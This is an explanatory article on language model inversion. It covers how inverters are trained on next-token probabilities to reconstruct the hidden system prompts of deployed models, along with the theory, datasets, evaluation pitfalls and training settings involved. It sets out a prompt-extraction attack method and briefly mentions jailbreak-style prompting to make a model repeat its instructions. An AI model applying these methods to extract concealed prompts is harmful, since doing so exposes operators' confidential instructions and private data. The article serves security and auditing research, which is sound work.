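# Training models to recover a prompt from a language model's next-token probabilities

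## The problem and why one probability vector can identify a prompt

A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next word is. Language model inversion is the task of recovering the prompt from the model's outputs. Usually the person reading the output also wrote the prompt and has nothing to recover. But many companies offer language models as a service and put their own instructions before the user's text. The user sees the replies but not these instructions.

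Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that next-word probabilities often contain enough information to reconstruct such instructions closely, and sometimes word for word. They trained a second model to write out the prompt from these probabilities. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to probabilities from several steps of generated text. In this research, the model with the concealed instructions is the target model, the concealed text is the hidden prompt, and the model that tries to write it out is the inverter.

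An attacker might want an inverter to recover a prompt that contains private information or that a company regards as a trade secret. An auditor might use the same technique to check what a deployed model's operator has told it to do. Morris and colleagues argue that concealed prompts make language models harder to scrutinise, evaluate and regulate, and Nazir and colleagues give both security and accountability as reasons to study the subject. An older method, a form of "jailbreaking", is to type a message that coaxes the model into repeating its instructions. This fails when the model refuses, whereas an inverter needs only the next-token probabilities.

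### From text to a vector of probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. Llama 2, the family of openly available models that Morris and colleagues used for their main experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long vector, called a hidden state, at each token. To predict the next token, it uses the hidden state at the final token to compute one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

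Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their natural logarithms, the log-probabilities, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logits survive, and only a constant has dropped out. For very unlikely tokens logarithms are the more convenient form, since they spread out numbers that would otherwise all sit next to zero. The complete list of 32,000 log-probabilities at one position is the log-probability vector. Below, v stands for the same list before taking logarithms.

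Software normally uses v to pick the next token and then discards it, which loses a lot of information. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Bogota". A question about Colombia's capital is a fair guess at the prompt, but many other questions have the same answer. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between prompts and responses as many-to-many, because sampling can turn one prompt into different replies and different prompts can lead to the same reply. The vector v involves no sampling, so it is fixed for a given model and prompt. It also includes a probability for each of the thousands of tokens that the model did not pick.

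### What the inverter has to learn

Let x be a prompt of T tokens and let v be the vector that the target model computes from it. Morris and colleagues set out to learn the conditional distribution p(x | v), the probability of each possible prompt given the vector. The training material consists of pairs: a known prompt, and the vector that the target model produced for it. The inverter builds up its answer one token at a time,

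p(x | v) = p(x₁ | v) · p(x₂ | x₁, v) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁, v)

so every token depends on the vector and on the tokens already written. This makes the inverter a language model in its own right, with a sense of what prompts usually look like. Where the vector leaves it uncertain, it fills the gap with something plausible, and that may be wrong.

An encoder-decoder model suits this task. The encoder turns an input sequence into a set of internal vectors, which the decoder uses at each step to generate an output sequence token by token. The encoder in Morris and colleagues' inverter was trained on text, so they first split the log-probability vector into blocks that the encoder could process as if they were words.

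These methods assume no access to the target model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, or to its activations, the intermediate values it computes. In the most generous case, they assume the service returns the whole probability vector. In others, it returns only the most likely tokens, the probability of a token on request, or text alone, with or without an option to raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. Someone must also be able to run the target model on known prompts to produce the pairs used for training.

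### Scoring a recovered prompt

Exact match is the share of prompts that an inverter recovers exactly. It is the strictest of the three usual scores, and a recovered prompt with one wrong comma scores the same as nonsense.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of tokens in the recovered prompt that also occur in the true one, and recall is the share of tokens in the true prompt that the inverter recovered. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). It does not depend on order, so a recovered prompt with all the right tokens in the wrong order would score 100%.

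BLEU, a score from machine translation, does account for order. For each run length from one to four tokens, it measures the share of runs in the recovered text that also appear in the true text. The score is 100 times the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty if the recovered text is shorter than the true text.

In one example from Morris and colleagues, the true prompt was "What are the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament?" and their inverter wrote "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?" Counting each word and the question mark as one token, the true prompt has 10 tokens and the recovered one has 12, with 9 in common.

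| Length of run | Runs in the recovered prompt | Also in the true prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 2 tokens | 11 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 3 tokens | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 tokens | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

The geometric mean of the shares is 0.53. The recovered prompt is longer than the true one, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 53. Precision is 9/12 and recall is 9/10, which gives a token F1 of 82%. Exact match is zero. BLEU is lower than F1 because one wrong word stops every run that contains it from matching. Neither BLEU nor F1 reflects how much each word matters. The inverter got nearly everything right except the kind of tournament, which was the point of the question.

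### One changed word, many tokens later

The vector serves only to predict the next token, and a word from fifty tokens back might have little bearing on that. Morris and colleagues tested whether such a word still affects the vector. They took 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia, showed GPT-4 the first ten words of each, and asked it to replace one word with a close synonym. They ran the original and altered paragraphs through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which has learned only to continue text, and compared the two output vectors at increasing distances from the replaced word.

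They compared the vectors in two ways. One was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution q departs from another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The other measure was the Hamming distance between the two vectors at 16 bits per entry, which is the number of bits that differ. If the model lost the information about the swapped word as the text continued, both measures should fall to zero. The KL divergence can do so, but the Hamming distance stayed above zero far beyond the swap.

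Both can be true because KL divergence weights each token's change by that token's probability, so the few likely tokens determine almost all of it. By Morris and colleagues' figures, the 1,000 likeliest tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, which leaves 2% for the other 31,000. Suppose those 31,000 share it equally, and that swapping a word in the prompt doubles the probability of half of them and halves the rest, with the likely tokens shrinking slightly to compensate. The KL divergence is then about 0.005, the same as between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. Yet 31,000 of the 32,000 log-probabilities have moved by 0.69, a large and easily detectable change. These changes matter little for predicting the next word, but they are useful for recovering the prompt.

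Hamming distance counts a flip in a number's least significant bit the same as a flip in its most significant bit, so it detects very small changes but is a poor measure of their size. The differing bits in the experiment show that an early word still affects the vector, but not that anyone could tell from the bits which word it was.

### Room for the information

Comparing the sizes of a prompt and a probability vector also suggests that the vector can identify the prompt, though this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Choosing one token from 32,000 takes just under 15 bits, so a 64-token prompt needs at most about 960 bits, and ordinary English needs far fewer because most token sequences are gibberish. A vector of 32,000 entries at 16 bits each occupies 512,000 bits, more than 500 times as many.

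This shows only that the vector is large enough to hold the prompt. A model whose output depended only on the prompt's last token would also produce 512,000 bits every time, but it would have only 32,000 different output vectors. Each would carry 15 bits about the last token and nothing about the other 63. Having enough possible outputs is necessary for telling all inputs apart, but far from sufficient. The 512,000 figure also overstates the vector's capacity because its entries can't vary independently. The output vectors lie in a space of much lower dimension, a fact that Nazir and colleagues exploit.

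Whether inversion can work therefore depends on three separate claims. The first is that no two prompts give the same vector, so each vector identifies one prompt. The second is that this remains true after a computer rounds the numbers. The third is that a trained network can find the prompt from the vector. The quality of the evidence varies widely between these claims.

### Uniqueness in exact arithmetic

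*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, with probability one, no two different prompts lead to the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the usual design of language models, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier tokens. It requires a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length, and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for common choices such as the GELU activation function. The initial weights must also come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

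The squared distance between two prompts' hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Any choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, the construction switches off the rest of the network so that the hidden state is just that token's vector plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, it sets one attention head, a component that copies information between positions, to copy almost entirely from the first mismatch. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same hidden state. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all of them at once.

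Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has zero probability of pushing the weights onto the curve, though it could in principle. A gradient-descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside another set of measure zero, it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. The proof also covers training on small batches of data.

Someone can still cause collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Prompts that differ only in those two tokens then become indistinguishable. The guarantee also doesn't cover rounding or non-smooth components.

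The same group searched for collisions in real models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, The Pile (a large mixed text collection) and Python code, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token hidden states, and found no collisions. In the final layers of four of the models, the smallest distance between any two prompts ranged from 0.62 to 9.02, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest neighbours, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows around 10²⁸⁸ sequences of 64 tokens, far too many to test, so these experiments are a check on the theorem and could not replace it.

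An inverter receives probabilities rather than hidden states, and softmax discards some information, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the earlier proof to probabilities in an appendix. Hu and colleagues study subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that does not visibly contain it, and they needed to know that a model's outputs determine its prompt. The step from hidden state to probabilities is also real-analytic, so the earlier proof carries over if at least one choice of weights gives two given prompts different probabilities. They propose using the normalised hidden state of one prompt as the output weights for the first token in the vocabulary, that of the other prompt for the second token,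 and zeros for the rest. Each prompt then gives its highest logit to a different token. They present this as a proof sketch and an immediate consequence of the earlier work. The argument looks sound, and it requires every condition of the original theorem.

### Uniqueness after rounding

The problematic condition is exact arithmetic. Computers store weights and activations in a limited number of bits, so the weights of any real model lie on a finite grid. Such a grid has measure zero, so a result that holds "with probability one" may fail at every point on it. In practice, whether two prompts can be distinguished depends on how far apart their outputs are compared with the size of the rounding.

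von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, makes this precise. Take a finite set of prompts and find the smallest distance m between any two of their hidden states. As long as rounding moves every hidden state by less than m/2, no two can meet, and beyond m/2 some disturbance exists that would merge a pair. If a hidden state has d coordinates and the rounding step is δ, no state moves by more than √d · δ/2, so a step smaller than m/√d is safe. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 coordinates, the step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance.

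He then measured this on a pool of 100,000 texts with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. He found no collisions in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, or about 16 levels per coordinate, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4-bit models and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights and left the resulting hidden states at higher precision. The two findings are compatible because coarse rounding harms uniqueness much more when applied to the hidden states than to the weights.

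Ordinary text may be easier to recover than long, repetitive text. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating a sequence's last token once more can leave its final hidden state arbitrarily close to the original, provided the sequence is long enough and the influence of position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, they compared strings of ones that differed in length by a single digit. At a length of about 50, the difference between the hidden states was already near the limit of numerical precision. Strings of varied digits had to be longer before this happened, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states apart. These results are consistent with the injectivity theorem, which requires hidden states to differ but sets no minimum difference. But they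 mean that some prompts can be recovered exactly only in theory, and no inverter should be expected to distinguish a string of 50 ones from a string of 51.

The collision tests all concern hidden states. A service instead returns probabilities computed from those states, which may be rounded more coarsely. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of several commercial models from 20 log-probabilities each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used bfloat16. In bfloat16, a logit between 16 and 32 can only be a multiple of 0.125, so small differences between prompts disappear for many individual tokens, but a difference could still show up somewhere among the tens of thousands of tokens.

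Morris and colleagues tested how much rounding hurts an inverter. In a reduced setting, with short prompts and the smallest GPT-2 as the target, they trained one inverter on 16-bit vectors and another on 32-bit vectors. The BLEU scores were 38.5 and 39.7, each with a standard error of 1.5, so the difference could easily be chance. At that level of accuracy, then, the missing bits do not limit the inverter.

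### Finding the prompt

A prompt can be the only one that fits the output and still be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues provide a search procedure, SipIt, that is guaranteed to recover the prompt, but it requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt, not just the last. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the second position, continuing to the end of the prompt. For a prompt of T tokens, this takes at most T times the vocabulary size trials, or about two million for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. Using gradients to guide the search usually finds the right token much sooner.

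On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while the same procedure with candidates in random order took more than an hour. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

The method requires the intermediate hidden states. With only the final state, there is no way to confirm the first token before guessing the rest, and trying every combination would take 10²⁸⁸ attempts. Nikolaou and colleagues write that recovery from the final state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

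Even when all the hidden states are available and only one prompt matches them, recovery depends on the search method. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tackled the same GPT-2 problem with a different gradient method, which adjusts a continuous stand-in for each token and converts it to a real token only at the end. The baseline recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web text exactly. More steps and a wider choice of candidates at the end raised this to 97.5%, compared with 100% for SipIt on the same kind of text.

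An inverter of the kind Morris and colleagues trained receives only a single probability vector. It has no access to the language model's weights and cannot determine the prompt one position at a time. It has to learn the mapping from vectors to prompts from examples, and that mapping may be hard to learn. Von Strauss found that, for the pairs of prompts that are hardest to separate, each changed token moves the last hidden state less when the prompts are longer. The injectivity results don't limit how many training examples a network would need to learn such fine distinctions, or guarantee that it could learn them at all.

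## Collecting prompts and recording the target model's probabilities

The first step is to make training pairs of prompts and probability vectors. The pairs need no manual labeling because the correct answers are the prompts themselves, which are already known.

### Making the pairs

Morris and colleagues gathered 2.33 million prompts, set a maximum length of 64 tokens, and recorded Llama 2's probabilities for the token after each prompt. Recording them takes one run of the network (a forward pass) per prompt, without generating a reply. They set aside a random 1% of the prompts and their probabilities for testing and trained on the rest. They trained separate inverters for the base and chat models.

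The length limit has to apply before the target model runs. Recording the vector for a 90-token prompt and then cutting the stored text to 64 tokens would teach the inverter to give a wrong answer. In a deployed service, the last position usually comes after both the hidden instructions and the user's message, and the training pairs should copy that layout as closely as possible. Nazir and colleagues put the same question, "Who are you?", after every system prompt (the instructions an operator gives a chat model) when they recorded outputs.

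One per cent of 2.33 million prompts is about 23,000, but Morris and colleagues seem to have scored only a small fraction of these. Their exact-match rates of 23.4% for the chat model and 26.6% for the base model correspond to 60 and 68 prompts out of 256. The standard errors of almost 3 percentage points also fit a sample of about that size.

### What Instructions-2M contains

The collection is called Instructions-2M. Each entry consists of a user prompt, joined to a system prompt if there is one. Morris and colleagues give these sizes and average lengths, from which the shares follow:

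| Source | Prompts | Share | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMini | 1,826,928 | 78.3% | 20.7 |
| GPTeacher | 88,933 | 3.8% | 15.4 |
| T0 | 80,427 | 3.4% | 32.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 77,840 | 3.3% | 20.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 77,840 | 3.3% | 20.9 |
| Alpaca | 51,280 | 2.2% | 13.2 |
| arXiv math | 50,488 | 2.2% | 7.1 |
| WizardLM, coding | 41,090 | 1.8% | 25.0 |
| WizardLM, general | 26,530 | 1.1% | 23.9 |
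| Dolly | 10,684 | 0.5% | 11.9 |

Most of the prompts come from LaMini, so an inverter trained on this set mostly learns to recover LaMini-style prompts, and a test set drawn from it at random has the same bias. The average prompt across all sources has about 20 words, and most should fit within 64 tokens. The T0 prompts are the most likely to be longer.

Morris and colleagues note that the set also covers only a narrow range of personal information, and they suggest that more varied data could improve the recovery of names and dates. Nazir and colleagues, who trained on the same prompts, think that a large and diverse collection of real system prompts would greatly help in recovering such prompts.

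The exact composition of the dataset is uncertain because the paper's text and table list different sources. In the text, Morris and colleagues name ShareGPT, Unnatural Instructions, Chatbot Arena and a set of prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which are all missing from the table. The table also includes arXiv math, which the text doesn't mention. Its ten rows add up to the stated total of 2,332,040, so the four missing sources probably contributed little or nothing. ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena contain messages that people typed to chatbots, so without them the dataset is more artificial than the text implies.

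The rows for Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions are identical, but two separate collections are unlikely to match in both size and average length. Morris and colleagues left both rows unchanged in the version published at ICLR in 2024. It looks more likely that the same prompts went into the set twice than that the table contains a copying error, although a copying error would be the simplest explanation. Without one of the two rows, the table adds up to 2,254,200 prompts, so the missing source would need between about 71,000 and 81,000 prompts to bring the total to 2.33 million. This comparison is only useful if the total wasn't calculated from the faulty table.

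### Duplicates across a random split

In that case, 77,840 prompts have an exact copy elsewhere in the set. If a random 1% is held out for testing, the copy of a duplicated test prompt has a 99% chance of being in the training data, with the same probability vector. Duplicated prompts would make up about 6.7% of the test set, and the score on them would measure memorization.

The available scores don't show whether this happened. Nazir and colleagues trained an inverter that reached a BLEU of 80.2 on test prompts from Self-Instruct, well above its 71.8 on the whole test set. But it also reached 80.5 on Alpaca, which has only one row in the table.

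Near-duplicates, prompts that share most of their wording but differ in a name, a number or a topic, are harder to count. They are likely in several of the sources, because models that write thousands of instructions tend to reuse their phrasing. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Alpaca as the output of an OpenAI model and Self-Instruct as instructions that language models generated with the help of earlier generated ones. Any repetition in LaMini would have the most effect because of its size.

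In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the true prompt was "Registration feb 21:15 Make this lower case", and their inverter wrote "Registration 28 February 2011 20:39 Make this lower case". It recovered the familiar template and the month but made up the rest of the date. Recognising a family of prompts requires much less information from the probability vector than reconstructing an unfamiliar sentence, and it still receives a good deal of partial credit.

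Near-duplicates raise BLEU and token F1 more than exact match, because exact match also requires recovering the part that varies. The scores are still a fair estimate of performance on hidden prompts from the same families, but they overestimate performance on a company's own instructions, which probably have no close match in the training data.

A stricter test would group similar prompts and assign whole groups to training or testing, or hold out an entire source. Morris and colleagues describe no such grouping. They did test on two outside collections, one of coding prompts and one of messages to an AI assistant, and scores were lower there. The loss of near-duplicates and the changes in topic and length could each have contributed to the drop. Coding was also not a new subject for the inverter, because its training data included more than 41,000 coding prompts.

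### Storing the vectors or computing them again

A vector takes up far more room than its prompt. At 32 bits, or four bytes, per number, 32,000 numbers come to 128 kilobytes, roughly a thousand times the size of a 20-word prompt. Morris and colleagues give the figure for 10 million vectors, 1.28 terabytes. The same arithmetic gives the size of other training sets:

| Records | Numbers per record | Bits per number | Total |
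|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million single vectors | 32,000 | 32 | 1.28 TB |
| Instructions-2M, single vectors | 32,000 | 32 | 299 GB |
| Instructions-2M, single vectors | 32,000 | 16 | 149 GB |
| 2 million records of 16 steps, full vectors | 512,000 | 32 | 4.1 TB |
| 2 million records of 16 steps, compressed | 67,136 | 32 | 537 GB |

The last row is an estimate for the multi-step inverter of Nazir and colleagues, who report needing over 500 gigabytes. At each step, they keep values for only 100 more tokens than the hidden state has coordinates, or 4,196 values for a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates. Compression matters even more with a larger vocabulary. With Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, 2 million uncompressed 16-step records would fill 16.4 terabytes.

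The alternative is to run the target model during training and discard each vector after use. This saves disk space but takes much more computation, because training goes through the data many times. Morris and colleagues made 100 passes, so the target model would have had to process about 231 million prompts instead of 2.3 million. The target model is also much larger than the inverter. By a common estimate, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and a training step takes six, so running a 7-billion-parameter target takes about ten times as much computation per token as training a 222-million-parameter inverter. Nazir and colleagues found that generation by the target model was the main limit on training speed. Storing its outputs removed that limit, but disk space then became the next one.

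Computing vectors on the fly makes sense when each prompt is needed only once or a few times, as in a short trial run, an evaluation, or training with so many new prompts that none is repeated. In vec2text, the code library for the 2023 inverter, the sample training command reads stored vectors, while the evaluation example computes new ones instead for 200 coding prompts.

Anyone reproducing the published inverter needs to change some settings in that training command. The command uses GPT-2 as the target, a limit of 128 tokens, and 100,000 warm-up steps, when the learning rate gradually rises early in training, while the paper reports Llama 2, 64 tokens and 25,000 steps. vec2text links to all 2.33 million prompts under the name "one-million-instructions", so the download is easy to mistake for a smaller set.

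### Training on too little data

Ye and colleagues retrained the 2023 single-step inverter on far fewer prompts as a baseline for their own method, which reuses the target model's weights and, they argue, needs much less data. They took 15,000 prompts for training and 500 for testing from each of eight collections that also appear in Instructions-2M. The retrained inverter averaged a BLEU of 21.47 and an exact match rate of 0.05%, compared with a BLEU of 58 and an exact match rate of 23% for the original on the chat model. The retrained inverter's only exact matches were on LaMini, at a rate of 0.4%. On a separate set of synthetic system prompts, also with 15,000 for training, its BLEU was 9.58 and it had no exact matches.

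Even the average BLEU of 21 is inflated by a score of 63.50 on arXiv math. The other seven collections range from 8.52 to 19.78 and average 15.5. Two mathematical prompts that Ye and colleagues print suggest why arXiv math scores so much higher. Both begin "You are an AI Assistant expertise in math." One then asks about an algorithm for finding signal patterns, the other about Pythagoras' theorem and special relativity. If an inverter guessed the second prompt when the first was correct, it would score a BLEU of 47, counting words and punctuation marks as tokens, despite getting the question completely wrong. The inverter apparently made this kind of error on arXiv math. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the recovered and true prompts would lead to similar replies, and it answered yes for only 0.75% of them.

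The amount of data may not be the only cause of the collapse, because the setup also differed in other ways. Ye and colleagues kept the same network size and peak learning rate, but they set no limit on prompt length, which lets in longer and harder prompts. They also fine-tuned the target model on each collection before recording its outputs, so their inverter worked from a different model's probabilities. That might have made the task easier or harder.

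Training was also much shorter, with 25 passes instead of 100. For 15,000 prompts, that is 375,000 training examples, counting repeats, about 600 times fewer than in the original. The learning rate warmed up over 10,000 steps, so if each collection had its own inverter and each step used more than 37 examples, training would have ended before the learning rate finished rising. Some of the gap could therefore come from the inverter not having finished learning from its data.

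The mix of test prompts, by contrast, explains almost nothing. Weighting the eight BLEU scores by each collection's size in Instructions-2M only lowers the average from 21 to 20. A clean experiment would vary only the number of prompts and keep the target model, length limit and training schedule fixed. The ablations of Morris and colleagues change one part of the design at a time, but they all use one million examples, so they don't test the effect of the number of prompts.

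Another baseline in the same study gives better evidence that data matters. Output2prompt is an inverter that uses the target model's written reply instead of its probabilities. Ye and colleagues trained it on the same small collections, with the same size of network and only one pass through the data, and it reached a BLEU of 35.34 and an exact match of 3.99%. With the full Instructions-2M, the two designs perform almost equally on Llama 2 Chat, where Nazir and colleagues list BLEU scores of 56.8 for output2prompt and 58.3 for the best single-step inverter. The single-step inverter's performance therefore drops much more when training data is scarce. This is probably partly because both designs start from a network already trained on text. That network can process a written reply from the start, but it has to learn from the training pairs what each of the 32,000 positions in a probability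 vector means.

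## Building and training the encoder-decoder

Morris and colleagues built their single-step inverter from T5, a family of encoder-decoder models that Google trained on ordinary text. T5's encoder takes a sequence of word embeddings, each a list of d numbers, so the main design problem is how to feed the log-probability vector into it. This choice affected the results more than any other that Morris and colleagues tested.

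### Cutting the vector into pseudo-embeddings

In T5-base, the version behind the main results, d is 768. Morris and colleagues cut the log-probability vector into consecutive blocks of 768 numbers and passed each block through a small neural network of its own:

cᵢ = MLPᵢ(log v[d(i−1) : di]), for i = 1, …, ⌈|V| / d⌉

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and v[a : b] means entries a through b − 1 of v, counting from zero. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Its output cᵢ, the pseudo-embedding, is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder processes it as if it were the i-th word of a sentence.

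The vector's 32,000 entries need 42 blocks of 768. The first 41 are full, and the last holds the remaining 512 entries and 256 zeros. The published formula adds these zeros to the probabilities before taking the logarithm, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in practice they must be added afterward. A log-probability of zero normally means certainty, but it does no harm here because these places hold the same value in every example.

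Each block has its own network, so every token in the vocabulary has its own learned weights. This is possible because each token has a fixed place. Counting tokens from zero, token 10,000 is always the 17th number in block 14, and token 16 is always the 17th number in block 1. If all the blocks shared one network, it would multiply the numbers for these two unrelated tokens by the same weights, and two blocks with the same values would produce the same pseudo-embedding. The encoder would then have to infer from the order of the sequence which tokens each block described. T5 is of little help here because, as Nazir and colleagues point out, it uses relative positions, so it has weights for the distance between two inputs but none for a particular position.

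Morris and colleagues did not test a shared network, so this reasoning is the only support for using separate ones. Separate networks make the model moderately larger. The paper doesn't state how wide they are, but with one hidden layer of 768 units, each would have about 1.2 million weights. All 42 would then add about 50 million to the 222 million in T5-base.

The block scheme passes 32,256 numbers to the encoder, so it doesn't need to discard anything at this stage. Compressing the whole vector into a single embedding of 768 numbers would be simpler, but it would shrink the input 42-fold before it reaches the encoder.

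### From pseudo-embeddings to a prompt

Inside the encoder, a mechanism called self-attention lets each of the 42 positions draw on all the others, so evidence from different blocks can combine for the first time. Suppose the tokens "goal" and "league" are in different blocks and both have unusually high probabilities. Together, these probabilities suggest a prompt about football. The encoder can detect this combination, but neither block's own network can.

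The encoder produces 42 output vectors, and the decoder consults them each time it writes a token, through cross-attention. From the text written so far, the decoder computes a query vector q. From each encoder output, it computes a key kᵢ and a value uᵢ. It then takes a weighted average of the values,

Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

so the outputs whose keys best match the query count the most. The query changes with every token, which allows the decoder to rely on some blocks for the first word of the prompt and on others for the last. The input always has 42 positions, whether the prompt had 5 tokens or 60. The decoder has to judge the length for itself and ends the prompt by producing a special stop token.

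Little in this setup is specific to probabilities. In *llama3_inversion_t5-base_single*, millicentli used the same code library to adapt T5-base for recovering text from a single activation of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The released model has about 300 million parameters, somewhat more than T5-base alone, presumably because it adds layers that convert the activation into encoder inputs.

### The training objective

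Training adjusts the weights so that the decoder gives the true prompt as high a probability as possible. For a prompt of T tokens, the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, v)

summed over t from 1 to T. If the decoder gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The optimiser works out how each weight affects the loss and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. These corrections pass back through the decoder and the encoder into the 42 small networks, which is how the networks learn what each place in the vector means.

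Such a decoder is usually trained with teacher forcing, which means feeding it the true earlier tokens at every step, even where it would have guessed wrong. *Rep2Text* (2025) describes the same procedure for a later inverter that reads the target model's hidden state at the last token. An adapter, a small trainable network, converts that hidden state into inputs for a second language model, which writes the text. Training can update the adapter alone or both the adapter and the second model. *Rep2Text* also includes label smoothing, which gives the true token slightly less than the full probability in the training target and spreads the rest over the vocabulary. This is meant to limit overconfidence so that the inverter works better on new hidden states.

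Teacher forcing makes training efficient because the model can process all positions of a prompt at once. When the prompt is unknown, however, the inverter must rely on its own earlier tokens instead of the correct ones it saw in training. In the poker example from the first section, the inverter wrote "standard" where the prompt had "sit-and-go". "Texas hold'em" is a natural continuation of "a standard", and the decoder had never had to recover from its own mistakes during training.

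Even a small error rate per token compounds over a whole prompt. An inverter that picks the right token 93% of the time when the earlier tokens are correct would recover only 23% of 20-token prompts exactly, if its errors were independent. The cross-entropy loss also weights all tokens equally, so getting an article wrong adds as much to the loss as getting a name wrong if the inverter gave both correct tokens the same probability.

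Suhail and colleagues apply the same kind of loss to a different architecture. They reverse the order of the tokens in complete sequences and train an ordinary language model on the result, so it learns to predict each token from the ones that originally followed it. The model needs no separate encoder because the later text is already in its context. Their loss covers every position in the sequence after the first, whereas the encoder-decoder learns only from the tokens of the prompt. This gives more training signal per example, but the input is text, so it lacks the probabilities of the tokens the target model did not choose.

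### Choosing the output

Morris and colleagues define the inverter's output as the prompt with the highest total probability, x* = argmax Dec(x, Enc(c)), where c stands for all the pseudo-embeddings. No one can score every possible prompt, so a practical system has to approximate this search. Nazir and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step and never revises earlier choices.

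Greedy decoding can miss the most likely prompt. Suppose the decoder gives "Write" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Describe" 0.4. If the best continuation of "Write" has a probability of 0.5 and the best continuation of "Describe" has 0.9, the full prompts have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "Write" and ends with the less likely prompt. Beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, would catch this case but takes more computation.

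### Training settings

Morris and colleagues give these settings for the main inverters:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | T5-base, 222 million parameters |
| Maximum length | 64 tokens |
| Passes through the training data (epochs) | 100 |
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Learning rate after warm-up | 0.0002, constant |
| Warm-up | 25,000 steps, linear |
| Number format | bfloat16 |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. The linear warm-up brings it to 0.00004 by step 5,000. Small early steps make sense because the new networks start untrained and could otherwise disrupt what T5 learned from text. Adam scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients.

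The table omits the batch size, the number of examples in each step. The sample command in vec2text uses 16 per processor. On one processor, a pass through the 2.31 million training prompts would take about 144,000 steps, and the whole run would take 14.4 million. The 25,000-step warm-up would cover roughly a sixth of the first pass on one processor, but about 1.4 passes on eight. Changing the number of processors therefore changes how much data the inverter is trained on before the learning rate reaches its full value.

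The same library has a command for an older task, recovering text from sentence embeddings. That command also starts from T5-base but uses a learning rate of 0.001 and 128 examples per processor, so anyone switching between the tasks needs to change both numbers.

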